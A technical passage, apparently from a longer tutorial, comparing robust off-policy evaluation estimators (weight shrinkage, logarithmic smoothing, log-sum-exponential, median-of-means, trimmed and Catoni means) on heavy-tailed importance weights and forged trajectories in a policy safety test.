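The limit that gives the most accurate estimate is usually too high for a good lower bound. For the policy worth 0.40 in the running example, a limit of about 40 minimizes the mean squared error of IS, while a limit of about 7 gives the highest truncated lower bound. Any limit below 27 also gives trajectories with nine A's the same weight as those with ten, whose unclipped weights are four times as large. Smooth shrinkage reduces large weights but preserves their order.

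## Shrinking large weights smoothly

A smooth correction replaces clipping's fixed limit with a curve that shrinks large weights more than small ones. Researchers developed such corrections mainly for learning, where a program improves a policy by following the gradient of its estimated performance. Smooth corrections preserve the gradient from large weights, which clipping removes. Researchers also wanted estimates that are rarely far from the truth when the weights have a long tail. Neither aim requires protection against forged trajectories, and with the usual settings a few of them can still do a lot of harm.

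### Averaging each weight with 1

In 2021, Metelli, Russo and Restelli, in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, proposed replacing each weight $w$ with

$$w_\lambda = \frac{w}{1-\lambda+\lambda w}, \qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

This is a weighted harmonic mean of $w$ and 1. It equals $w$ when $\lambda=0$ and 1 when $\lambda=1$, and it never exceeds $1/\lambda$ when $0<\lambda<1$.

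They were motivated by a weakness of plain importance sampling (IS). They proved that in some problems its error is at least of order $\sqrt{I_2/(\delta n)}$ with probability $\delta$, where $I_2$ is the mean squared weight (21.6 in the ten-step example). These problems have a rare outcome with a huge weight, which ruins the estimate if it appears even once in the log. With the correction, the error is at most of order $\sqrt{I_2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. For a $\delta$ of one in a million, this reduces the factor that depends on $\delta$ from 1,000 to 3.7. Statisticians call this behavior *subgaussian* because averages of normally distributed values have it too.

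The guarantee holds for a particular $\lambda$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_e) \ge \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_\lambda(H_i)\,g(H_i) - (2+\sqrt3)\sqrt{\frac{2I_2\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}}, \qquad \lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{3I_2n}}.$$

In the running example, this $\lambda$ is 0.0078, which shrinks a weight of 110 to 59 and a weight of 27 to 23. The margin is 0.63. It falls at a good rate as trajectories are added, but its constant is too large for 1,500 trajectories. A policy that always succeeds has an expected estimate of 0.89 and a lower bound of about 0.26, so even this policy fails the test.

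*Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, their 2025 follow-up, shows that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems. In its simulation with normal distributions and 1,000 samples, the average error was 5.84 for IS, 4.22 for clipping and 3.52 for the corrected weight. Choosing $\lambda$ from the data, by solving an equation that contains the average squared corrected weight, reduced the error to 2.06. Forged trajectories with large weights raise this average, which lowers $\lambda$ and weakens the correction.

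The bias can go in either direction, because the correction also raises weights below 1. If a trajectory in the running example succeeds only when it contains five or fewer A's, the evaluation policy's performance is 0.033, but the expected estimate is 0.060 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.62 at $\lambda=1$, where it equals the behavior policy's performance. The guarantee above allows for this bias, but a clean-data bound that accounts only for random variation would not.

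### Implicit exploration

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, study contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per episode. A website sees a visitor, for example, chooses an advertisement and records whether the visitor clicks. Their estimator adds a constant $\gamma$ to the behavior policy's probability in each weight:

$$w_\gamma = \frac{\pi_e(A\mid S)}{\pi_b(A\mid S)+\gamma}.$$

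The name comes from earlier work on bandits, where adding $\gamma$ has an effect similar to mixing some random exploration into the behavior policy. The weight can't exceed $1/\gamma$, and the bias is always downward if rewards are non-negative. Its exact size is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \frac{\pi_e(a\mid S)}{\pi_b(a\mid S)+\gamma}\,r(S,a)\right],$$

where $r(S,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$. For one policy, the true performance is at least the estimate minus $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\gamma n)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

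Gabbianelli and colleagues treat overestimation and underestimation separately in their proof. When rewards are non-negative, one very large weight can make an importance-weighted estimate far too high, but the estimate can't be equally extreme on the low side. They therefore advise against using two-sided inequalities for such estimates. A safety test needs protection only against overestimates.

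They compared their method with clipping on a data set of one million examples of letters, using 20 behavior policies and 20 settings of the parameter. The two methods performed almost identically, even when some behavior probabilities were as low as $10^{-100}$.

In the running example, however, implicit exploration shrinks all the weights by the same factor. The behavior policy gives every action a probability of 0.5, so adding 0.05 to that probability at each step multiplies each weight by $(0.5/0.55)^{10}\approx 0.39$. A forged trajectory therefore keeps the same share of the total weight. The method helps when large weights come from actions that the behavior policy rarely takes, but here they come from a long run of fairly common actions.

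### Logarithmic smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, started from the bound instead of the estimator. They derived a family of confidence bounds for many ways of shrinking weights, then searched for the estimator that gives the tightest one. With $X_i = w(H_i)g(H_i)$ for the weighted returns, the result is

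$$\mathrm{LS}_\lambda = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\ln(1+\lambda X_i)}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda>0.$$

For small $\lambda X_i$ the logarithm is close to $\lambda X_i$, so small values hardly change. The contribution of larger values grows only logarithmically. At $\lambda=1$, a successful trajectory with a weight of 110 counts as 4.7, a weight of 27 counts as 3.3, and a weight of 0.11 counts as 0.10. The bias is always downward because $\ln(1+x)\le x$. The variance is at most $1/(\lambda n)$, although the estimator has no upper limit.

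The guarantee has a short proof. Each $1+\lambda X_i$ has mean $1+\lambda J$, where $J$ is the true performance. For independent trajectories, the product of all $n$ terms therefore has mean $(1+\lambda J)^n$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative variable exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms and solving for $J$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

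$$J \ge \frac1\lambda\left[\exp\left(\lambda\,\mathrm{LS}_\lambda-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n\right)-1\right] \ge \mathrm{LS}_\lambda-\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

The proof requires that $\lambda$ be fixed without looking at the returns and that the returns not be negative. The second condition excludes doubly robust estimators, whose terms can have either sign. The proof doesn't require an upper bound on the weights or an estimate of the variance. Sakhi and colleagues also prove that their bound is always at least as tight as the one for implicit exploration with $\gamma=\lambda/2$.

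This bound works well in the running example. The next table compares it with the truncated bound, which clips the weighted returns. Here $\lambda=1/\sqrt n\approx 0.026$, the value from the paper's evaluation experiments.

| 95% lower bound | Bad policy | Good policy | Always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.78 |

The good policy still fails, but it would pass with a typical log of about 3,200 trajectories, while the truncated bound requires about 13,000.

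### The log-sum-exponential estimator

The estimator of Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applies the exponential function to each weighted return, averages the results, and then takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\lambda = \frac1\lambda\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda X_i}\right), \qquad \lambda<0.$$

Because $\lambda$ is negative, $e^{\lambda X_i}$ is 1 for a failed trajectory and close to 0 for a success with a huge weight. Increasing an already large $X_i$ therefore barely changes the estimate. The estimator approaches IS as $\lambda$ approaches 0. By Jensen's inequality, it can't exceed the plain average, so its bias is downward.

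Behnamnia and colleagues assume that the mean of $X^{1+a}$ is at most some number $\nu$, for an $a$ between 0 and 1, so the variance of the weighted returns may be infinite. They show that with $\lambda=-n^{-1/(1+a)}$, the policy with the highest estimate falls short of the best candidate by at most an amount of order $n^{-a/(1+a)}$, with high probability. When the variance is finite, $a=1$ gives the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The constants in this bound depend on $\nu$, so calculating it requires knowing such a $\nu$.

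A simple lower bound avoids this requirement. Every $e^{\lambda X_i}$ lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits its true mean from above. Jensen's inequality then converts that limit into a lower bound on performance:

$$J \ge -\frac1{|\lambda|}\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-|\lambda|X_i}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for any fixed $\lambda$ and independent trajectories, however heavy the tail.

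The bias does not disappear with more data if $\lambda$ stays fixed. Behnamnia and colleagues tested their estimator on a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 1 and infinite variance. At $\lambda=-0.1$, its bias was 0.16 with ten samples and still 0.16 with 10,000. Its mean squared error was nevertheless lower than that of the plain average, at 0.06 versus 1.02 over 10,000 repetitions with 1,000 samples each.

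### Fifteen forged trajectories

If someone adds 15 forged trajectories to the 1,500 in the running example, each with a weight of 110 and a return of 1, the plain mean for the bad policy rises by about 1.1. With logarithmic smoothing at $\lambda=1$, each forged trajectory counts as $\ln(111)\approx4.7$, so the estimate rises by about 0.05.

For the log-sum-exponential estimator, the worst a forged trajectory can do is add a zero to the sum while increasing the count. Adding $k$ trajectories therefore raises the estimate by at most

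$$\frac1{|\lambda|}\ln\frac{n+k}{n},$$

which is $\ln(1515/1500)\approx0.01$ for $\lambda=-1$. This limit holds for any weight and any return, even an impossible one caused by a misplaced decimal point.

The next table compares the estimators, most of them at two settings. The small values of $\lambda$ suit clean data.

| Estimator | Always succeeds, clean log | Bad policy, clean log | Bad policy, 15 forged | Rise |
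|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Corrected weight, $\lambda=0.0078$ | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Corrected weight, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Implicit exploration, $\gamma=0.05$ per step | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.026$ | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=1$ | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
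| Log-sum-exponential, $\lambda=-0.026$ | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Log-sum-exponential, $\lambda=-1$ | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Handling heavy tails and resisting corruption require different values of $\lambda$. On clean data, large values are rare but genuine, so the best $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero as the log grows, and the bias fades. If 1% of a growing log is forged, shrinking $\lambda$ in this way brings the estimator back toward IS, and the rise climbs back toward 1.1. Keeping the rise small requires keeping $\lambda$ away from zero, so the bias remains.

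This bias can be severe. With log-sum-exponential at $\lambda=-1$, a policy that always succeeds has an estimate of 0.29, below the threshold of 0.30, so no policy could pass even without a safety margin. The estimator resists the forged trajectories mainly because any trajectory with a large weight, including a genuine one, adds little to the estimate.

Smooth curves also have no advantage over clipping if the only aim is to limit each trajectory's influence with the least bias. Among all corrections that never raise a weight and never exceed $c$, clipping at $c$ reduces every weight the least. For example, with clipping at 9.9, the expected estimate for a policy that always succeeds is 0.73, and 15 forged trajectories raise the bad policy's estimate by about 0.10. The corrected weight at $\lambda=0.1$ allows nearly the same rise, but the expected estimate for the policy that always succeeds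 is only 0.59.

### Testing the lower bounds

A safety test needs a valid lower bound on the policy's value, even if its estimate resists forged data. At $\lambda=0.026$, the logarithmic smoothing estimate of a policy worth 0.30 averages about 0.25, but random variation alone can push it well above 0.30.

The next table gives the success rate a policy needs to pass in a typical clean log, assuming success doesn't depend on the actions. The last column gives the number of forged successes with ten A's that make the bad policy pass.

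| Lower bound | Success rate needed | Forged trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=0.026$ | 44% | 6 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda=1$ | 76% | 62 |
| Clipping at 9.9, Hoeffding | 84% | 73 |
| Log-sum-exponential, $\lambda=-0.3$ | 90% | 147 |

The bound that accepts the most good policies is also the least robust to forged data, since six forged trajectories, only 0.4% of the log, are enough to make it accept a bad policy. At $\lambda=-0.3$, the log-sum-exponential bound still holds up when nearly 10% of the log is forged, but it accepts only almost perfect policies. Some of this robustness comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, as it does for IS.

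### Experiments with noisy rewards and wrong probabilities

Sakhi and colleagues tested their method on 11 public classification data sets. They turned each data set into a bandit problem by treating its labels as actions. Choosing the correct label gave a reward of 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, and choosing any other label gave it with probability $\epsilon$, with the noise level $\epsilon$ set to 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Their bound was tighter than those of the competing methods across about 500 combinations of data, policies and noise.

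They gave detailed results for a chess data set with $\epsilon=0.2$. The table shows the gap between the bound and the true performance, as a fraction of the true performance.

| Bound | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.362 | 0.035 |
| Implicit exploration | 0.373 | 0.041 |
| Clipping, empirical Bernstein | 0.917 | 0.138 |
| Self-normalized weights, Efron–Stein | 1.000 | 0.257 |

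The improvement is large over older bounds but small over implicit exploration. In a separate test, each method chose among four policies, including the behavior policy. Over 110 trials, the method based on logarithmic smoothing never chose a policy worse than the behavior policy, while methods using ordinary IS and WIS estimates sometimes did.

They also used a linear version of their estimator to learn new policies. In 200 trials, the learned policies achieved 36.8% of the largest possible improvement on average, and the bound guaranteed 26.3%. Implicit exploration produced policies of about the same quality, though with weaker guarantees.

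The reward noise in these experiments is part of a policy's true performance, just as luck is part of a patient's response to a treatment. The experiments therefore show that the bound handles random rewards, but not how it performs when rewards are corrupted, for example because someone recorded them wrongly.

Behnamnia and colleagues trained policies to recognize handwritten characters in the EMNIST data set after switching each recorded reward of 1 to 0 with a probability of 10% or 50%. In other runs, they imitated errors in estimated behavior probabilities by multiplying each weight by a random factor with an average of 1. The factor's variance was 0.2 for small errors and 100 for large ones. The next table shows the accuracy of the learned policies over three runs, starting from a behavior policy with an accuracy of 79.4%.

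| Estimator | Clean | Half of successes lost | Small probability errors | Large probability errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exponential | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| Corrected weight | 88.6% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 80.9% |
| Logarithmic smoothing (linear) | 88.6% | 85.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| Implicit exploration | 87.4% | 83.3% | 88.4% | 77.5% |

Log-sum-exponential did best of these four when the probabilities were badly wrong. When rewards were lost, it beat the corrected weight by only 0.2 points, and another method, optimistic shrinkage, beat both with 89.1%. The scores of the last two estimators in the table varied by more than three points between runs in some conditions, so three runs aren't enough to rank them reliably.

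For a safety test, the lost rewards are less worrying than added ones. Losing half the successes at random halves every policy's expected reward and leaves their order unchanged, so a learner can still find the best one. An attacker would instead add successes where the weights are largest. In their 2025 experiments, Metelli and colleagues randomly switched 25% of the rewards, in both directions, across 110 settings. The corrected weight with its theoretical $\lambda$ performed about as well as WIS, which can give a misleading estimate when a single trajectory is forged.

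Behnamnia and colleagues also compared estimators on rewards with no upper limit. In the heavier-tailed of two settings, the mean squared error was 0.67 for log-sum-exponential, 0.78 for logarithmic smoothing and 1.84 for implicit exploration, but 134 for clipping and 165 for the corrected weight. Clipping and the corrected weight limit only the weight, and the extreme values in this problem came mostly from the rewards. Returns in a safety test lie between 0 and 1, so the advantage of the other three estimators matters there only if the log contains returns outside that range that nobody has filtered out.

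Their theory covers noisy rewards too. The limit on the learned policy's shortfall contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{\lambda^2},$$

where TV measures how far the noise has shifted the distribution of rewards. A larger $|\lambda|$ reduces this term and increases the bias, which is the same conflict as in the running example. But the result also assumes a limit on the weighted returns after the noise. An attacker who forges large weights can push them past a limit based on clean data, and the theorem doesn't cover forged actions at all.

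*Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2024) compared common weight corrections within one theoretical framework and found that the standard ones worked well. Together with the near-tie between clipping and implicit exploration, this result suggests that the exact shape of the correction curve often matters less than how strongly it shrinks the weights.

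### From one decision to many steps

The results for implicit exploration, logarithmic smoothing and log-sum-exponential apply to single decisions. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) extends logarithmic smoothing to data that arrive in successive batches, with a policy update after each, but every record is still one decision. Sakhi and colleagues expect longer episodes to require new bounds, and Behnamnia and colleagues point to the dependence between records as the main obstacle.

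That obstacle applies to methods that treat every step as a separate record. A safety test with whole-trajectory weights uses one weighted return per trajectory, and these returns are independent if the trajectories are. The short proof for logarithmic smoothing and the Hoeffding bound for log-sum-exponential then apply without change. The theorem for the corrected weight covers any two distributions, including distributions over trajectories.

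The guarantees still hold for longer trajectories, but they become much less useful. Going from ten steps to 20 increases the mean squared weight, which raises the margin for the corrected weight from 0.63 to 2.9 with the same 1,500 trajectories. With logarithmic smoothing at $\lambda=1$, the expected estimate for a policy that always succeeds falls from 0.35 to 0.18.

In the 20-step problem, where the largest weight is about 12,000, 15 forged trajectories raise the IS estimate by about 120. Logarithmic smoothing limits the rise to 0.09, twice the ten-step figure, and log-sum-exponential at $\lambda=-1$ still limits it to 0.01.

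One could instead shrink the ratio at each step and multiply the results, but the shrinkage compounds. With $\gamma=0.05$, implicit exploration multiplies every weight in the example by 0.39 over ten steps and by 0.15 over 20. Adding $\gamma$ once, to the probability of the whole sequence of actions, shrinks the weights even more. Each sequence of ten actions has a probability of about 0.001 under the behavior policy, so $\gamma=0.013$ (which corresponds to $\lambda=0.026$ in logarithmic smoothing) reduces every weight by 93%.

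## Medians of block means, trimmed means and Catoni's estimator

Clipping and smooth shrinkage change each weighted return before averaging. Other robust methods replace the average itself. Median-of-means averages the values in small groups and takes the median of those averages. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values and averages the rest, and Catoni's estimator limits the influence of extreme values. All three handle heavy-tailed data well in theory, but they behave very differently on the weighted returns of the ten-step example.

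### Median-of-means

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Divide the $n$ trajectories at random into $B$ blocks of $m = n/B$.
2. Average the weighted returns within each block.
3. Return the median of the $B$ block means.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, give a short proof that this works. Let $\mu$ be the true mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single value. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block mean lies within $2\sigma/\sqrt m$ of $\mu$ with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further away only if at least half of the block means are, and the chance of that is at most $e^{-B/8}$. With $B = \lceil 8\ln(1/\delta)\rceil$ blocks, the estimate $\hat\mu$ therefore satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

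$$|\hat\mu-\mu| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

If we know only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the plain mean is essentially $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. Median-of-means therefore has the same advantage over the plain mean at small $\delta$ as the corrected weight of Metelli and colleagues.

The method still works if the variance is infinite, as long as $M = \mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^{1+a}$ is finite for some $a$ between 0 and 1. With $\lceil 8\ln(2/\delta)\rceil$ blocks, the error is then at most

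$$8\left(\frac{12M^{1/a}\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{a/(1+a)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The plain mean improves at the same rate in $n$, but its error bound contains the factor $\delta^{-1/(1+a)}$. For $a = 0.5$, halving either bound takes eight times as much data. This case matters because a log of importance weights can behave as though their variance were infinite.

### Thirty blocks or 31

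With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula $\lceil 8\ln(2/\delta)\rceil$ gives 30 blocks of 50 trajectories. Fifteen corrupted trajectories can each fall into a different block and spoil half of the 30 blocks. The median of 30 numbers is normally the average of the 15th and the 16th, and the 16th now comes from a spoiled block. If each corrupted trajectory is a success with ten A's, it adds about 2.2 to its block's mean, and the estimate for the bad policy typically ends up above 1.

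One more block prevents this. With 31 blocks, at least 16 are clean, so the median is at most the largest clean block mean. In general, there must be more than twice as many blocks as corrupted trajectories, a condition that *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) uses in its proofs.

But the largest clean block mean can still be too high for a safety test. Among 16 clean blocks from the bad policy, at least one usually contains a genuine success with nine or ten A's, and the largest mean is typically about 0.69, above the threshold of 0.30. If the 15 forged trajectories fall into blocks at random, some land in the same block, so they spoil only about 12 blocks. The estimate is then typically about 0.27, but it still exceeds 0.30 in roughly 40% of logs.

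### The median lies below the mean

The weighted returns are very skewed. Trajectories with nine or ten A's carry 37.6% of the total weight, but about 58% of clean blocks of 50 contain none of them, and the means of these blocks are usually too low. The means of the other blocks are often far too high, but how high they are doesn't affect the median.

For a policy that always succeeds, the typical estimate is 0.84 instead of 1. Only 40% of the good policy's trajectories with nine or ten A's succeed, so about 81% of blocks contain no such success. The good policy's typical estimate is 0.27, so it fails the test even without a safety margin. The bad policy's typical estimate is 0.12. The bias also grows with the number of steps. In the 20-step version, blocks of 50 give a typical estimate of about 0.44 for a policy that always succeeds.

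This error is mostly on the cautious side. If a policy is worth exactly 0.30 and success doesn't depend on its actions, the median of 31 block means exceeds 0.30 in fewer than 2% of clean logs. But the median itself is not a valid 95% lower bound in general, because skewness can also make it too high. Suppose a policy is so close to the old one that all its weights are near 1, and it succeeds 99% of the time. About 60% of blocks of 50 then contain no failure, so the median is close to 1 and slightly overestimates the policy's value.

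More data removes the bias only if the number of corrupted trajectories doesn't grow with the log. With 15,000 trajectories and 31 blocks, nearly every block contains several trajectories with nine or ten A's. But if 1% of the log is always corrupted, the number of blocks must exceed 2% of the number of trajectories, so each block has fewer than 50 trajectories no matter how large the log is.

De Juan and Mazuelas quantified this effect. For distributions with finite variance, corrupting a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data causes an error of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$, which no estimator can improve on across the whole class. Median-of-means achieves this order for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.4. For symmetric distributions such as Student's $t$, its error can fall to order $\sigma\varepsilon$. But for some skewed distributions with thin tails, it can't do better than order $\sigma\varepsilon^{2/3}$,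 while the trimmed mean comes close to $\sigma\varepsilon$. They attribute median-of-means' larger error to the same problem, that the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean.

Their guarantee for finite variance also requires many more blocks than the simple condition does. At $\delta = 0.05$, their formula gives at least 369 blocks of about four trajectories each. The good policy's typical estimate would then be about 0.05.

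### The trimmed mean

The ordinary trimmed mean sorts the values, removes the $r$ smallest and the $r$ largest, and averages the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, recommend

$$r = \lfloor\varepsilon n\rfloor+\lceil\ln(4/\delta)\rceil$$

when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data may be corrupt. The error then has one term of order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the corruption and another of order $\sigma\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$ for chance. Both terms are optimal up to a constant, and the result extends to distributions with infinite variance.

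In the running example, a budget of 15 corrupted trajectories gives $r = 15 + 5 = 20$. The 20 smallest weighted returns are zeros or tiny numbers, so removing them changes almost nothing. The 20 largest include nearly all the successes with nine or ten A's. Trimming both ends equally therefore still biases the estimate downward, because only the upper end has a long tail. In a typical clean log, the estimate is 0.62 for the policy that always succeeds, 0.19 for the good policy and 0.08 for the bad one.

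The trimmed mean does resist corruption well, however. Fifteen forged successes with ten A's are among the 20 largest values, which are trimmed, so 15 genuine large values that would otherwise have been removed stay in the average. The bad policy's estimate rises only from 0.08 to 0.13. With logarithmic smoothing at $\lambda = 1$, it rises by about the same amount, but the estimate for the policy that always succeeds is only 0.35.

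The analyst has to trim enough values to remove all the forged trajectories. If only ten values are removed from each end, five forged trajectories remain and the bad policy's estimate is about 0.57. Overestimating $\varepsilon$ is safer than underestimating it, though it discards more genuine data.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, analyze a version that splits the data into two halves of $N$ values each. It works as follows:

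1. Set $\tau = 8\varepsilon + 12\ln(4/\delta)/N$.
2. Sort the first half and find the values that cut off a fraction $\tau$ at the bottom and at the top.
3. In the second half, replace anything beyond these two limits with the nearer limit, and average the results.

This estimator clips values at limits set by the ranks of the data. Splitting the data makes the proof easier because, once the limits are fixed, the values in the second half are independent and bounded. The limits are also hard to manipulate, because each forged value moves a rank by at most one place, however large the value is, whereas two forged trajectories can disable the clipping in the truncated bound.

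With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most a constant times $\sigma(\sqrt\varepsilon+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N})$. The constants make the method cap far too many values in the running example. With $N = 750$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\tau$ is 0.15, so the algorithm caps the top 15% of values. For the bad policy, the upper limit is typically 0.107, the weight of a success with five A's, and the estimate drops to 0.02. The estimate for the policy that always succeeds is about 0.42.

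Lugosi and Mendelson also prove that some loss is unavoidable. An attacker can change the largest values so that no method can distinguish the log from a clean log drawn from another distribution. For example, suppose a policy with a value of 0.62 fails whenever it takes A nine or ten times and otherwise succeeds. By changing about 16 failures to successes, an attacker can make its log look like a clean log from a policy that always succeeds. A lower bound that holds despite such changes therefore can't exceed about 0.62 for either policy.

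### Catoni's estimator

The plain mean is the number $\theta$ for which the differences $X_i-\theta$ add up to zero. In 2010, Catoni, in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, proposed applying a slowly growing function $\psi$ to these differences first and solving

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \psi\big(\lambda(X_i-\theta)\big)=0,\qquad \psi(x)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+x+x^2/2), & x\ge 0,\\ -\ln(1-x+x^2/2), & x<0.\end{cases}$$

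$\psi(x)$ is almost equal to $x$ near zero, so ordinary values count almost in full, but it grows only logarithmically for large $x$. Statisticians call $\psi$ an *influence function* because it determines how strongly each value affects the estimate. The left-hand side falls as $\theta$ rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

The scale $\lambda$ depends on $\delta$ and on an upper limit $v$ for the variance. With the best $\lambda$, the estimator satisfies

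$$\mu \ge \hat\theta-\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n-2\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant 2 under the square root is the best possible. Without a limit on the variance, Catoni's method can still choose a suitable $\lambda$ from the data, but it can't give a confidence interval that an analyst could compute. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance (2023)* extends the estimator to data with infinite variance, and the user then needs a limit on a lower moment instead.

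A safety test can calculate $v$ from the two policies. Because no return exceeds 1, the variance of the weighted returns is at most the mean squared weight, which is 21.6 in the example. When the action probabilities depend on the state, an analyst can calculate the mean squared ratio in each state and raise the largest of these to the power of the number of steps. This gives a valid upper bound, but it may be much larger than the actual variance.

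With $v = 21.6$, the margin in the example is 0.29. The estimates are close to the true values, at 0.98 for the policy that always succeeds, 0.39 for the good policy and 0.20 for the bad one. If success doesn't depend on the actions, a policy has to succeed about 61% of the time to pass in a typical log, compared with 44% for logarithmic smoothing, which needs no limit on the variance.

Catoni's estimator offers little protection against corrupted data at this setting. A forged success with ten A's still counts as about 94 instead of 110. Seven such forgeries are enough for the bad policy to pass, and 15 raise its estimate to 1.14. Catoni anticipated that his method would suppress far fewer outliers than classical robust statistics, where the point at which large values lose influence depends on the amount of contamination instead of the sample size. A larger $\lambda$ would resist forged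 data better but would add more bias.

### Comparing the error bounds and the estimates

The next table gives the two-sided error bounds for 1,500 clean values, in units of $\sigma$. Catoni's bound assumes that the analyst knows the variance.

| Estimator | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta$ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (Chebyshev) | 0.12 | 26 |
| Median-of-means | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Trimmed mean with sample splitting | 0.74 | 1.3 |
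| Catoni | 0.07 | 0.14 |

At the usual 95% confidence, the proven bound for median-of-means is about twice as wide as the plain mean's, and it becomes narrower only when $\delta$ is below about 0.006. The extra width comes partly from loose constants in the proofs. The actual errors can be much smaller, but a safety test has to use a proven bound. For the policy that always succeeds, $\sigma$ is 4.5, so the median-of-means margin is about 1.1 and even this policy would fail the test.

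The estimates for the running example show how much each method loses on clean data and how far 15 forged successes can move its result. The median-of-means figure in the last column applies when the forged trajectories fall into blocks at random.

| Estimator | Always succeeds, clean log | Good policy, clean log | Bad policy, clean log | Bad policy, 15 forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.29 |
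| Median of 31 block means | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Trimmed mean, 20 from each end | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Catoni, $v = 21.6$ | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

These estimators also guard equally against overestimates and underestimates, whereas a safety test mainly needs to avoid overestimates. Van Parys and Zwart (2025), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, study this one-sided problem for non-negative, heavy-tailed data. They point out that truncation, median-of-means and estimators like Catoni's all need information about moments to give guarantees. Their alternative is the lowest mean among all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recorded data. They prove that, for large samples, this is the least conservative estimate that keeps the chance of overestimation suitably small. The theory assumes clean data, so it covers rare genuine values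 but not forged ones.

### Heavy-tailed rewards in offline reinforcement learning

Most uses of these estimators in reinforcement learning deal with extreme rewards, not extreme weights. *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) started this line of work by showing that a truncated mean, median-of-means or Catoni's estimator lets a bandit algorithm learn almost as fast with heavy-tailed rewards as with bounded ones. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) extended the approach to problems with many steps. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (2025) is a more recent successor.

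*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies median-of-means to off-policy evaluation. Its method, ROAM, divides the logged trajectories into blocks and runs an existing evaluation algorithm on each. In the main version, the algorithm estimates a Q-function, which gives the expected future reward for each action in each state. ROAM takes the median of the blocks' Q-functions for every state and action, then averages over the starting states and the new policy's actions. A companion method, ROOM, uses the same idea to learn policies. Replacing the median with a lower quantile gives a more cautious estimate.

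They tested ROAM on Cartpole, a standard task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. The log contained 100 episodes from a policy that followed a trained policy 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. They added noise from a Student's $t$ distribution to the rewards and estimated the trained policy's performance, repeating each condition 100 times. Their methods were 1.5 to 30 times more accurate than the non-robust algorithms, measured by root mean squared error. The advantage shrank as the noise's tails became lighter. Averaging the block estimates instead of taking their median did not help, so the gain came from the median and not just from combining several estimates. The best version applied the median at every iteration of the evaluation algorithm.

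For policy learning, they added similar noise to the rewards in D4RL, a collection of standard data sets for simulated robots. Taking medians raised the scores of a leading algorithm by about 30% on one running task and about 200% in a simulated kitchen.

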